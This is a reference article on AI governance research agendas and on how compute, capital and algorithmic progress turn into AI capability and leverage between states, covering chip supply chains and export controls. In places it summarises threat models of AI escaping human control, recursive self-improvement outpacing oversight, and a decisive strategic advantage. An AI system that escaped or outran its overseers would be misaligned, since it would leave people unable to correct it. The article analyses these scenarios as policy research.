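# Compute, capital, algorithms and state power in AI governance research

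## What AI governance research agendas ask about power

AI governance is the study of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with power. Researchers ask whether a government or company with much better AI than its rivals could outgrow them, defeat them in war or watch its own citizens more closely, and what rules might prevent this. Since 2018, they have set out these questions in research agendas, which are documents that list useful questions to answer, group them and usually mark the most important.

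In 2018, AI governance had few of the textbooks and degree courses that teach newcomers to older disciplines what matters, and the knowledge it needs is scattered across political science, economics, law and computer science. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* gives lower barriers to entry and less duplicated work as reasons for mapping the field. Agendas are also a way to recruit researchers, since their authors can answer only a fraction of the questions themselves and hope that others will take up the rest.

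Developers train a modern AI model by running a very long calculation over a large body of data. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run a model, which researchers count in chips or arithmetic operations. *Capital* is the money that pays for chips, data centres, energy and staff. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that let a developer get a more capable system from the same compute. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general models at a given time. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little human involvement. Many authors call a fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

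### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

In *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sorted the field's questions into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI could do, what it takes to build and how hard it is to make safe. The second, AI politics, covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers compete and bargain over it. The third, ideal governance, covers what these parties would build if they could cooperate well enough, and Dafoe conceded that it was the least developed. He compares the three to parts of planning a city: studying the price and strength of steel, understanding the quarrels between developers and residents, and drawing the master plan.

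Within the first cluster, Dafoe names five likely inputs to AI progress: compute, talent, data, insight and money. Insight covers the ideas behind algorithmic progress. He asks researchers to measure how much of each input the main countries and organisations have and how fast the amounts are changing, and he singles out China as an actor that outsiders understood poorly. The breakdown by country and organisation makes this a study of power as well as a forecasting exercise, because world totals might help predict when AI will reach a given level but not who will reach it first.

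Counting one input alone could mislead, because the inputs depend on one another. Dafoe illustrates this with a progress function f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), in which output equals the scarcest input. If X is 0 and both Y and Z are 1, output is 0. Raising X to 1 immediately raises output to 1. Researchers call the stock of Y and Z that had been sitting idle an overhang. A country with plenty of chips and mediocre methods may therefore look weak until somebody publishes or steals a better method. The function exaggerates this dependence, because real inputs can partly replace one another and money buys a good deal of the other four.

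The order of Dafoe's questions implies a single causal chain, though he never states one. Inputs produce capability, which changes who has power, both between states and within them. Autonomous weapons, for instance, could let a dictator repress a population without the consent of military officers, whose reluctance has sometimes held leaders back. The prospect of such power sets off rivalry. Dafoe argues that where being ahead brings large gains, competitors have strong reasons to give up safety, transparency or democratic control for speed. Rivalry creates the need for institutions, from informal norms up to an international agency that would itself control the dangerous technology.

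Dafoe thinks governments could take over AI development and spend heavily on a race merely because they believe AI will decide military or economic contests, before any system has shown that they are right. Heavy state spending on AI is therefore evidence of what governments expect from it, but only weak evidence of what it can do.

### Two later agendas

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose main concern is human extinction from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) start from four ways states might respond to advanced AI and attach about 400 questions to them, whereas Dafoe starts from fields of study.

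The Light-Touch scenario resembles the world in which Barnett and Scher wrote, where private companies developed AI and governments mostly left them alone. The two researchers doubt that this can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters to national security.

In the US National Project scenario, the US government takes growing control of American AI development, tries to keep the technology from China and others, and races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at every kind of mental work. One way to get there is to have AI systems automate AI research. Winning the race would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

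In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, the great powers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks too dangerous, at first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme, by destroying data centres. For this to work, each project's security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough that a rival state can see what is going on.

Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and Halt scenario. States would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere (the Off Switch), and at some point use them to impose a moratorium that might last decades (the Halt). Barnett and Scher admit that the political will for a Halt does not exist, so for now they ask governments to preserve the option.

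Barnett and Scher grade each scenario on four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and the lock-in of a bad regime. They rate their preferred scenario low on the first three and middling on the last, and the National Project high on everything except misuse. These grades are judgements with no calculation behind them, and they depend on a premise that many AI researchers would dispute, that nobody will soon know how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend. Barnett and Scher say that, on this premise, it hardly matters whether China or the United States wins the race. A reader who finds the premise too gloomy will think the National Project less likely to end in loss of control, and will care much more about who wins. Barnett and Scher list this and their other contestable assumptions in an appendix.

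The third agenda comes from a frontier developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four areas for the company's new research arm to study: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI in everyday use, and AI that does AI research. The institute draws about 30 people from three existing research groups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

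The second and fourth areas contain the questions most closely related to power. Anthropic asks what the equivalent for an AI crisis would be of the American president's direct line to the Kremlin, which was meant for nuclear crises during the Cold War. It adds that the new line might connect a company to a state, or two companies. It also asks how to measure the overall speed of AI research, so that a sudden rise could warn of recursive self-improvement. It wants to design a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions. Finally, it asks whether governments or companies should hold the power to slow such an explosion, if people could slow it.

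| Agenda | Inputs it tracks | Route to power it fears | Remedy it studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Compute, talent, data, insight, money | A race between states; surveillance and weapons that entrench rulers | Norms, treaties, international agencies |
| Barnett and Scher | Compute, capital, talent, data, secret methods | One state automates AI research and dominates the rest, or loses control of what it built | A global Off Switch, then a Halt |
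| Anthropic | The speed of AI research; who adopts AI | AI research that compounds faster than people can oversee it; AI that helps attackers | Crisis hotlines, early warning, drills, points of intervention |

The agendas differ in what they want to do with the inputs in the first column. Dafoe wants to measure them. Barnett and Scher also want to guard them or cut off access to them, through export controls, chip monitoring and better security at AI companies. Anthropic's agenda hardly deals with stocks of compute or capital, and it has no question about competition among frontier developers. That gap is odd because the institute hopes to understand what might speed up AI research.

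### What has dated since 2018

The first agenda differs from the other two partly because AI has advanced since it was written. When Dafoe wrote it in 2018, AI systems were narrow. Each could solve one kind of problem, and they failed at simple common-sense puzzles. General models have since made that description obsolete. Dafoe also listed AI that speeds up AI research among the conceivable routes to sudden progress, and Anthropic now reports early signs of it in its own work.

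Dafoe also said basic AI research was open because researchers wanted credit for their results, whereas Barnett and Scher assume that companies hold secret methods worth stealing. Dafoe called scholarly attention to the subject "negligible", but *Advanced AI governance* covers hundreds of works and, by its author's estimate, still includes at most 70% of the research on many of its questions. Dafoe also cited a finding that the compute behind leading AI systems was doubling every three and a half months. Eight years at that pace would have multiplied it more than a hundred million times, well beyond what the world's chips could perform.

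Dafoe's most consequential premise was that China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship compared to other international arms races", which he counted among the few respects in which AI might suit international agreements better than other technologies do. He was comparing it with rivalries such as the Cold War, and he mentioned the trade war that the first Trump administration had begun, but the premise became less accurate as relations worsened. His later chapter of the same title, *AI Governance*, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, describes the two sides reducing their cooperation: the United States subsidising its own chip industry and blocking China's access to the most advanced chip-making machines, China shutting out most Western AI services, and politicians wary of joint research. Without a cooperative relationship, his case for agreement rests mostly on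 shared fear of catastrophe and on technical ways of checking compliance that nobody had yet built.

### Objections to the agendas

Critics most often object that these authors study disasters that may never happen while AI is already harming people. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports the sharpest version of this objection, from AI ethics researchers who argue that an elite worries about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm it in any other way, while biased algorithms harm minorities. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's safety policies in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

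Dafoe had anticipated the complaint. He wrote that his focus did not imply that extreme outcomes were likely, or even the most important. He gave several reasons for studying risks more than opportunities, including that risks often need earlier attention, that markets are less likely to deal with them, and that people gain a lot from avoiding losses. He gave only one reason for preferring extreme risks to moderate and small ones, which was that his readers cared about extreme stakes. That is candid but weak, since it doesn't explain why those readers care. In the handbook chapter, Dafoe adds that the two kinds of work overlap, and recommends solutions to present problems that will also work in extreme cases.

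Present-day and long-term concerns overlap on surveillance, since the same cameras and software are relevant to a protester today and to a theory of lasting dictatorship. How much such overlap helps in other areas depends on what researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the corporate AI papers it reviewed, and 6% of the academic ones, dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The similar shares suggest that the research agendas are not the main cause of this neglect, as does the fact that most of the corporate governance papers in the review studied how models perform in isolation from any use, not extinction.

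A second objection is that the agendas come from a small circle. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety research has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Dafoe named that movement among his intended readers. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI; and Holden Karnofsky of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. People from the organisations behind both later agendas therefore helped with the first.

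All three agendas treat AI-driven AI research as a turning point, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they come from the same circle. Its members share a sense of which questions matter, though they disagree bitterly about remedies. Barnett and Scher call the National Project strategy reckless and trace it partly to Amodei's own writing. The agendas offer little to persuade an outsider who doubts that these are the right questions. Barnett and Scher, for example, refer readers elsewhere for the argument that AI is likely to escape control.

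University researchers are not necessarily independent of the technology industry. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) cites a sample of 149 faculty members at four prestigious North American universities. Among those whose funding was known, about half had received money from large technology companies.

The third objection, which applies only to Anthropic, is that a company is studying its own industry. Anthropic answers that research on AI's effects requires close contact with frontier systems, and it promises to publish what it learns from that contact. It expects the results to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped draw up the agenda and is meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. The institute has also hired from outside, including the economist Anton Korinek, who is on leave from the University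 of Virginia. But Anthropic announced an expansion of its public policy team alongside the institute's launch, which invites suspicion. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* argues that a company's empirical findings lose credibility once people connect them with its policy agenda.

How much this matters depends on the question. On the speed of AI research, the company's defence is good because a handful of companies hold the best data. A biased source that publishes is more useful than a neutral one without access, provided outsiders get enough of the data to check it. Inside access counts for much less on whether governments or companies should be able to slow that research down, since Anthropic would be one of the companies slowed and internal data cannot settle who should have that authority.

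## How computing power, money and better algorithms produce AI capability

A developer turns money into a capable model in two steps. It buys or rents chips, which perform a certain number of arithmetic operations per dollar, and it runs a training method that gets some level of capability out of those operations. Researchers combine the two steps in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

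Algorithmic efficiency is the ratio of the operations an older method needs to the operations a new method needs to reach the same test score. A new method that needs half the operations has an efficiency of 2, and adopting it helps a developer as much as keeping the old method and buying twice as many chips. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an exploratory essay, names the same three ingredients. Dafoe's five inputs also fit the identity. Money and hardware together give compute, while talent, data and insight act mostly through algorithmic efficiency.

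The most recent growth rates for spending and hardware are in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The dashboard has no rate for algorithmic efficiency, so the figure below is a best guess by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, from its February 2026 publication *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Factor | What raises it | Growth per year |
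|---|---|---|
| Spending on training a frontier model | Bigger budgets | 3.5× |
| Operations per dollar | Better and cheaper chips | 1.49× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Better methods and better data | About 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50× |

The first two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. With Ho's guess for algorithmic progress included, effective compute at the frontier grows about fiftyfold a year, but his range allows anything from tenfold to 250-fold. Most of the uncertainty about how fast AI improves therefore comes from algorithmic progress, which company accounts don't show.

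Growth in physical computing power may slow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that leading companies have outpaced that growth by taking a growing share of the total, which they can't do forever. Longer training runs have also helped, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Its dashboard nevertheless describes the trends as likely to continue through 2030.

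### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the improvement that compute does not explain, much as economists attribute to productivity the growth that labour and capital do not explain. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line. With few models, the result can be absurd. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

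The other method is to assume an equation and fit it to many models at once. The best-known example comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an empirical rule that links a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its quantity of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same N and D, they attribute the difference to four years of better methods.

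They fitted versions of this equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), close to a threefold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, the efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Physical compute contributed more, growing about a millionfold over the same years. By a separate calculation, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

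Ho and colleagues cautioned that they never saw a 22,000-fold gain in their data and that recent methods might do little for small models. Their equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than they estimated. Ho calls this criticism potentially devastating.

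Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds gains of 16× to 60× a year. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate also includes the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver. Because it measures how fast followers catch up, it also includes whatever they learned from the leaders' models.

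Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month halving alongside a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3× based on the falling prices of open models. The three figures are close, but they are based on text prediction, one executive's impression and market prices, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

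### How far the gains depend on scale

OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain per year, V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, which Ho finds odd because the two designs are fairly similar.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All of them together, including the change of basic design, reduced it by 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The improvements overlap, so combining published efficiency gains exaggerates the total.

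The team then trained LSTMs, a common design for language models before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at an easy target to 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute levels gives an advantage of 352×. A better balance between model size and quantity of data contributes another 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two, which grow with compute, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a model that uses only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain is about 20×, less than hardware improved over a decade.

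Capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this line to distinguish methods that shift the whole line, which help every developer equally, from methods that make it steeper, which most help developers with the most compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough training compute to use them. This resembles Dafoe's scarcest-input function.

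That paper calls the case against simply multiplying algorithms by compute conclusive, which is too strong. The transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 comes from extrapolating a fitted line about a hundred-thousandfold. A small error in the slope would change that figure greatly. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the transformer's gain was only about 7× at a similar scale. The experiments also leave out changes in data and everything since 2023.

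Data may explain much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers have improved their training data more than the way their models learn. They have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic text written by other models. The leading laboratories also pay for data on a large scale. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Ho thinks that data and scale both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers.

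If progress comes mainly from scale-dependent methods, a country with a small, fixed stock of chips can copy every published method and still gain far less than 3× a year. It will also struggle to discover such methods, because they may look unremarkable in small experiments. A new method can put idle chips to use, as in Dafoe's overhang, but it helps a country without them much less. If progress comes mainly from data, a country short of compute has better prospects, because a developer can buy, filter or generate good data without owning the largest cluster.

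The size of the compute shortage also matters. The gains Gundlach and colleagues report are tiny at 10¹⁶ operations, but DeepSeek trains with more than a hundred million times that many. Scale dependence is therefore a severe obstacle for a poor country or a university, but probably a mild one for China.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) show why falling costs only partly erode the advantage of the rich.

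Their model has the same two steps as the identity. An investment *i* buys operations according to hardware prices, and algorithms turn those operations into performance *p*, so that p = f_a(f_h(i)). As both functions improve over time, reaching a given performance takes less money, so more developers can do it (the *access effect*). A given sum of money also buys higher performance, which benefits the biggest spender as well (the *performance effect*).

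Suppose that a new capability, such as finding flaws in software, appears once performance passes a threshold. A large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each spend a constant amount on compute. As efficiency rises, the large company crosses the threshold first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company can do new things that the other two cannot. Dangerous capabilities spread in the same way, so a government has a limited time to prepare defences between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

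The leader's advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so no amount of spending now gives a developer a meaningful lead at that task. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a competitor with even a tiny lead may capture most of the reward.

Pilz and colleagues relax their assumptions one by one. Large companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, and both widen the gap. The gap narrows when a company publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them, because other people can then use a model they could not have afforded to train.

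### DeepSeek and the open-weight gap

DeepSeek is a good test because it had much less compute than its American rivals. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and estimates the training compute of some of them. These are its figures from May 2026:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
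| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |

DeepSeek's models show the access effect. Twenty-six months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek far surpassed it with about a fifth of the compute. It also matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after that model's release, with about an eighth of the compute. Richer companies still kept reaching new levels of capability first, which is the performance effect. OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, months before DeepSeek released R1. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In the month DeepSeek released V3.2, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scores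 154.

Some of the figures fit less well. If the estimate is right, Grok 4 used over a hundred times as much compute as V3.2, but it scored only about one point higher, well within the margin of error. A large budget gives a developer the chance to lead, but xAI seems to have made poor use of that chance.

DeepSeek's speed is also hard to attribute to better algorithms alone, because developers who are behind can train on a stronger model's outputs, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho examines whether such methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. He guesses that distillation narrows the gap severalfold but does not close it. Distillation works less well as the receiving model gets smaller, and the frontier companies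 can withhold their best models. Copying published ideas does less to close the gap, because companies with more compute copy them too.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, show no sign of catching up with the best closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025 and, for cyber capabilities, six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

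Four months may underestimate the lag in general capability, because the average gap was eight index points, the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Either way, capabilities spread within a year and the best-resourced developers stay ahead, as Pilz and colleagues predicted. Even a short lag can be dangerous to those who are slow to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

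### Converting a compute lead into months

Governments usually discuss a lead in chips as a ratio, but what they need to know is how long it lasts. The following calculation is this reference's own. If a leader has L times the effective compute of a follower, and the follower's effective compute grows g-fold each year, the follower reaches the leader's present position after

t = ln L / ln g years.

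Suppose the lead is fivefold. If the follower's chips stay the same and its algorithms improve threefold a year, it needs ln 5 / ln 3 years, or about 18 months, to reach the leader's current level. If it also triples its physical compute each year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year and the time falls to ln 5 / ln 9 years, or about 9 months.

| Leader's advantage | Follower grows 3× a year | Follower grows 9× a year | Follower grows 50× a year |
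|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 18 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 25 months | 13 months | 7 months |

The last column uses the central estimate of growth at the frontier, g, and its results are close to the observed lag of open-weight models. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, because g is so uncertain that some value of it would fit almost any lag.

If the leader and the follower grow at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind and the ratio between them doesn't change. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag in months even if that ratio stays the same. But more progress then happens in each month, so a five-month lead in a fast period may matter as much as an 18-month lead in a slow one.

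Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the lag is longer for a follower who cannot get more chips. At the very small scale where Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of about 20× in a decade, efficiency grows only about 1.35× a year, and a fivefold lead would last more than five years. Distillation shortens the lag. DeepSeek closed an eightfold gap in training compute with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three months, which would require g to be about 4,000 if the formula accounted for every way of catching up. The table shows how a lead's duration depends on the follower's growth, but its results are poor forecasts for any particular company.

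### What the identity leaves out

Data appears in the identity only as part of algorithmic efficiency, although companies pay for it separately. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. A country could match a rival's chips and still lack this data, much of which is private.

The United States also has an advantage in talent. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays its junior researchers $100,000 to $200,000. Ho estimates that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Good researchers make algorithms more efficient, so a country that loses them will get less capability from its chips.

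Spending takes time to become compute because data centres have to be built and supplied with power. The largest are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one of that size takes about two years to build, which is longer than a lead of 9 or 18 months. A government that decides today to catch up by buying compute will have it only after the frontier has advanced for another two years.

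Compute also matters after training, because every use of a model consumes some. Reasoning models made this more important by using more computation at run time to produce better answers. Ho estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models improved results about as much as ten times the training compute would have. Demand for run-time computation appears to be growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chip counts are an imperfect guide to supply because memory and the links between chips improve too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. A country that downloads an open-weight model gets the capability but not the means to run a million copies of it, so the lag between open and closed models understates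 the advantage of having more chips.

The three factors are not independent, because finding better algorithms takes compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The figures above for DeepSeek's training compute leave out whatever the company spent on finding out what worked.

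A company that follows others should be able to skip some of this work by learning which ideas succeeded elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research compute, yet both used most of theirs for work other than final runs, so imitation evidently does not remove the need for experiments. A country that loses access to chips therefore trains smaller models at first and later falls behind in methods too.

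## How chips and investment become leverage between states

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can restrict chips more easily than ideas or data. Someone has to manufacture chips, ship them and supply them with power, and a government can intervene at each step. Ideas and data are harder to contain because methods leak, researchers move and copying a dataset costs almost nothing.

### Why compute is the easiest input to control

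*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms and talent.

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes and sit in buildings that satellites can photograph. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.

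Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two people also can't use the same operations at the same moment. A published algorithm has neither feature. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent.

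Finally, leverage comes from a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few companies dominate several steps and newcomers need many years and billions of dollars to join them.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input above medium on any. The ratings are judgements, and the one for excludability depends on who is trying to exclude users. A cloud company can cut off a customer in seconds, but a government can't do the same once it has let a chip leave the country, because the chip's new owner decides who uses it. Detectability also varies with scale, since a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide but a server with eight is easy to hide. Satellites can find a data centre without revealing what its computers are doing, which makes it harder to verify an international agreement by monitoring compute.

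### From lithography to the cloud

Chip-making depends first on lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. The technology took decades to develop. A manufacturer with older machines can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and spoils more chips.

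| Step | What it supplies | Dominant companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Design | The plan of the chip | Nvidia, with Google and Amazon designing their own (US) |
| Fabrication | The finished processor | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Packaging | Processor and memory joined in one unit | TSMC and others, mostly in Taiwan |
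| Cloud service | Computing time for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) |

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Memory gets less attention but has become just as important, because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. A country that can make good processors but not high-bandwidth memory therefore still has a shortage of AI chips.

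In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the power these chokepoints give states. Networks of finance, data and trade tend to grow around a few hubs, because a hub is more useful when many others already connect to it. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

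The United States has less direct leverage over chips, since ASML and TSMC are foreign companies. It influences them by lobbying allied governments and by using the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. But using a chokepoint gives every target a reason to develop alternatives.

China also controls a chokepoint in chip-making. According to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026), China has about 90% of the rare earths that chip-making requires and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. In 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths. But China would probably lose more than the United States from a general break in trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at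 2.7 times that of the United States.

### Who holds AI compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be leading supercomputing powers, had marginal shares. Companies owned 40% of the total in 2019 and 80% in 2025, so governments now control most compute only through the laws they impose on its owners.

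The dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The national shares are accurate only if disclosed systems resemble undisclosed ones, and Google, for one, publishes little about where it deploys its own chips.

Customs records offer a better method, because almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI used these records and estimates of Chinese production to calculate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap is widening, with the American share of new compute reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful on average.

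Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the count. The lowest figure leaves out smuggled chips, which probably add about three percentage points. The highest comes from the partial 2025 dataset. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses 11%, but it measures electrical power, which overstates China's share of computing because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The best estimate is about 10%, and the American share is at least five times China's on any of these counts.

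The largest sites differ even more. Researchers compare different types of chip in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same arithmetic. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

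### American export controls and Chinese responses

The first American restrictions covered chip-making equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for all advanced AI chips bound for China, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too. It relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

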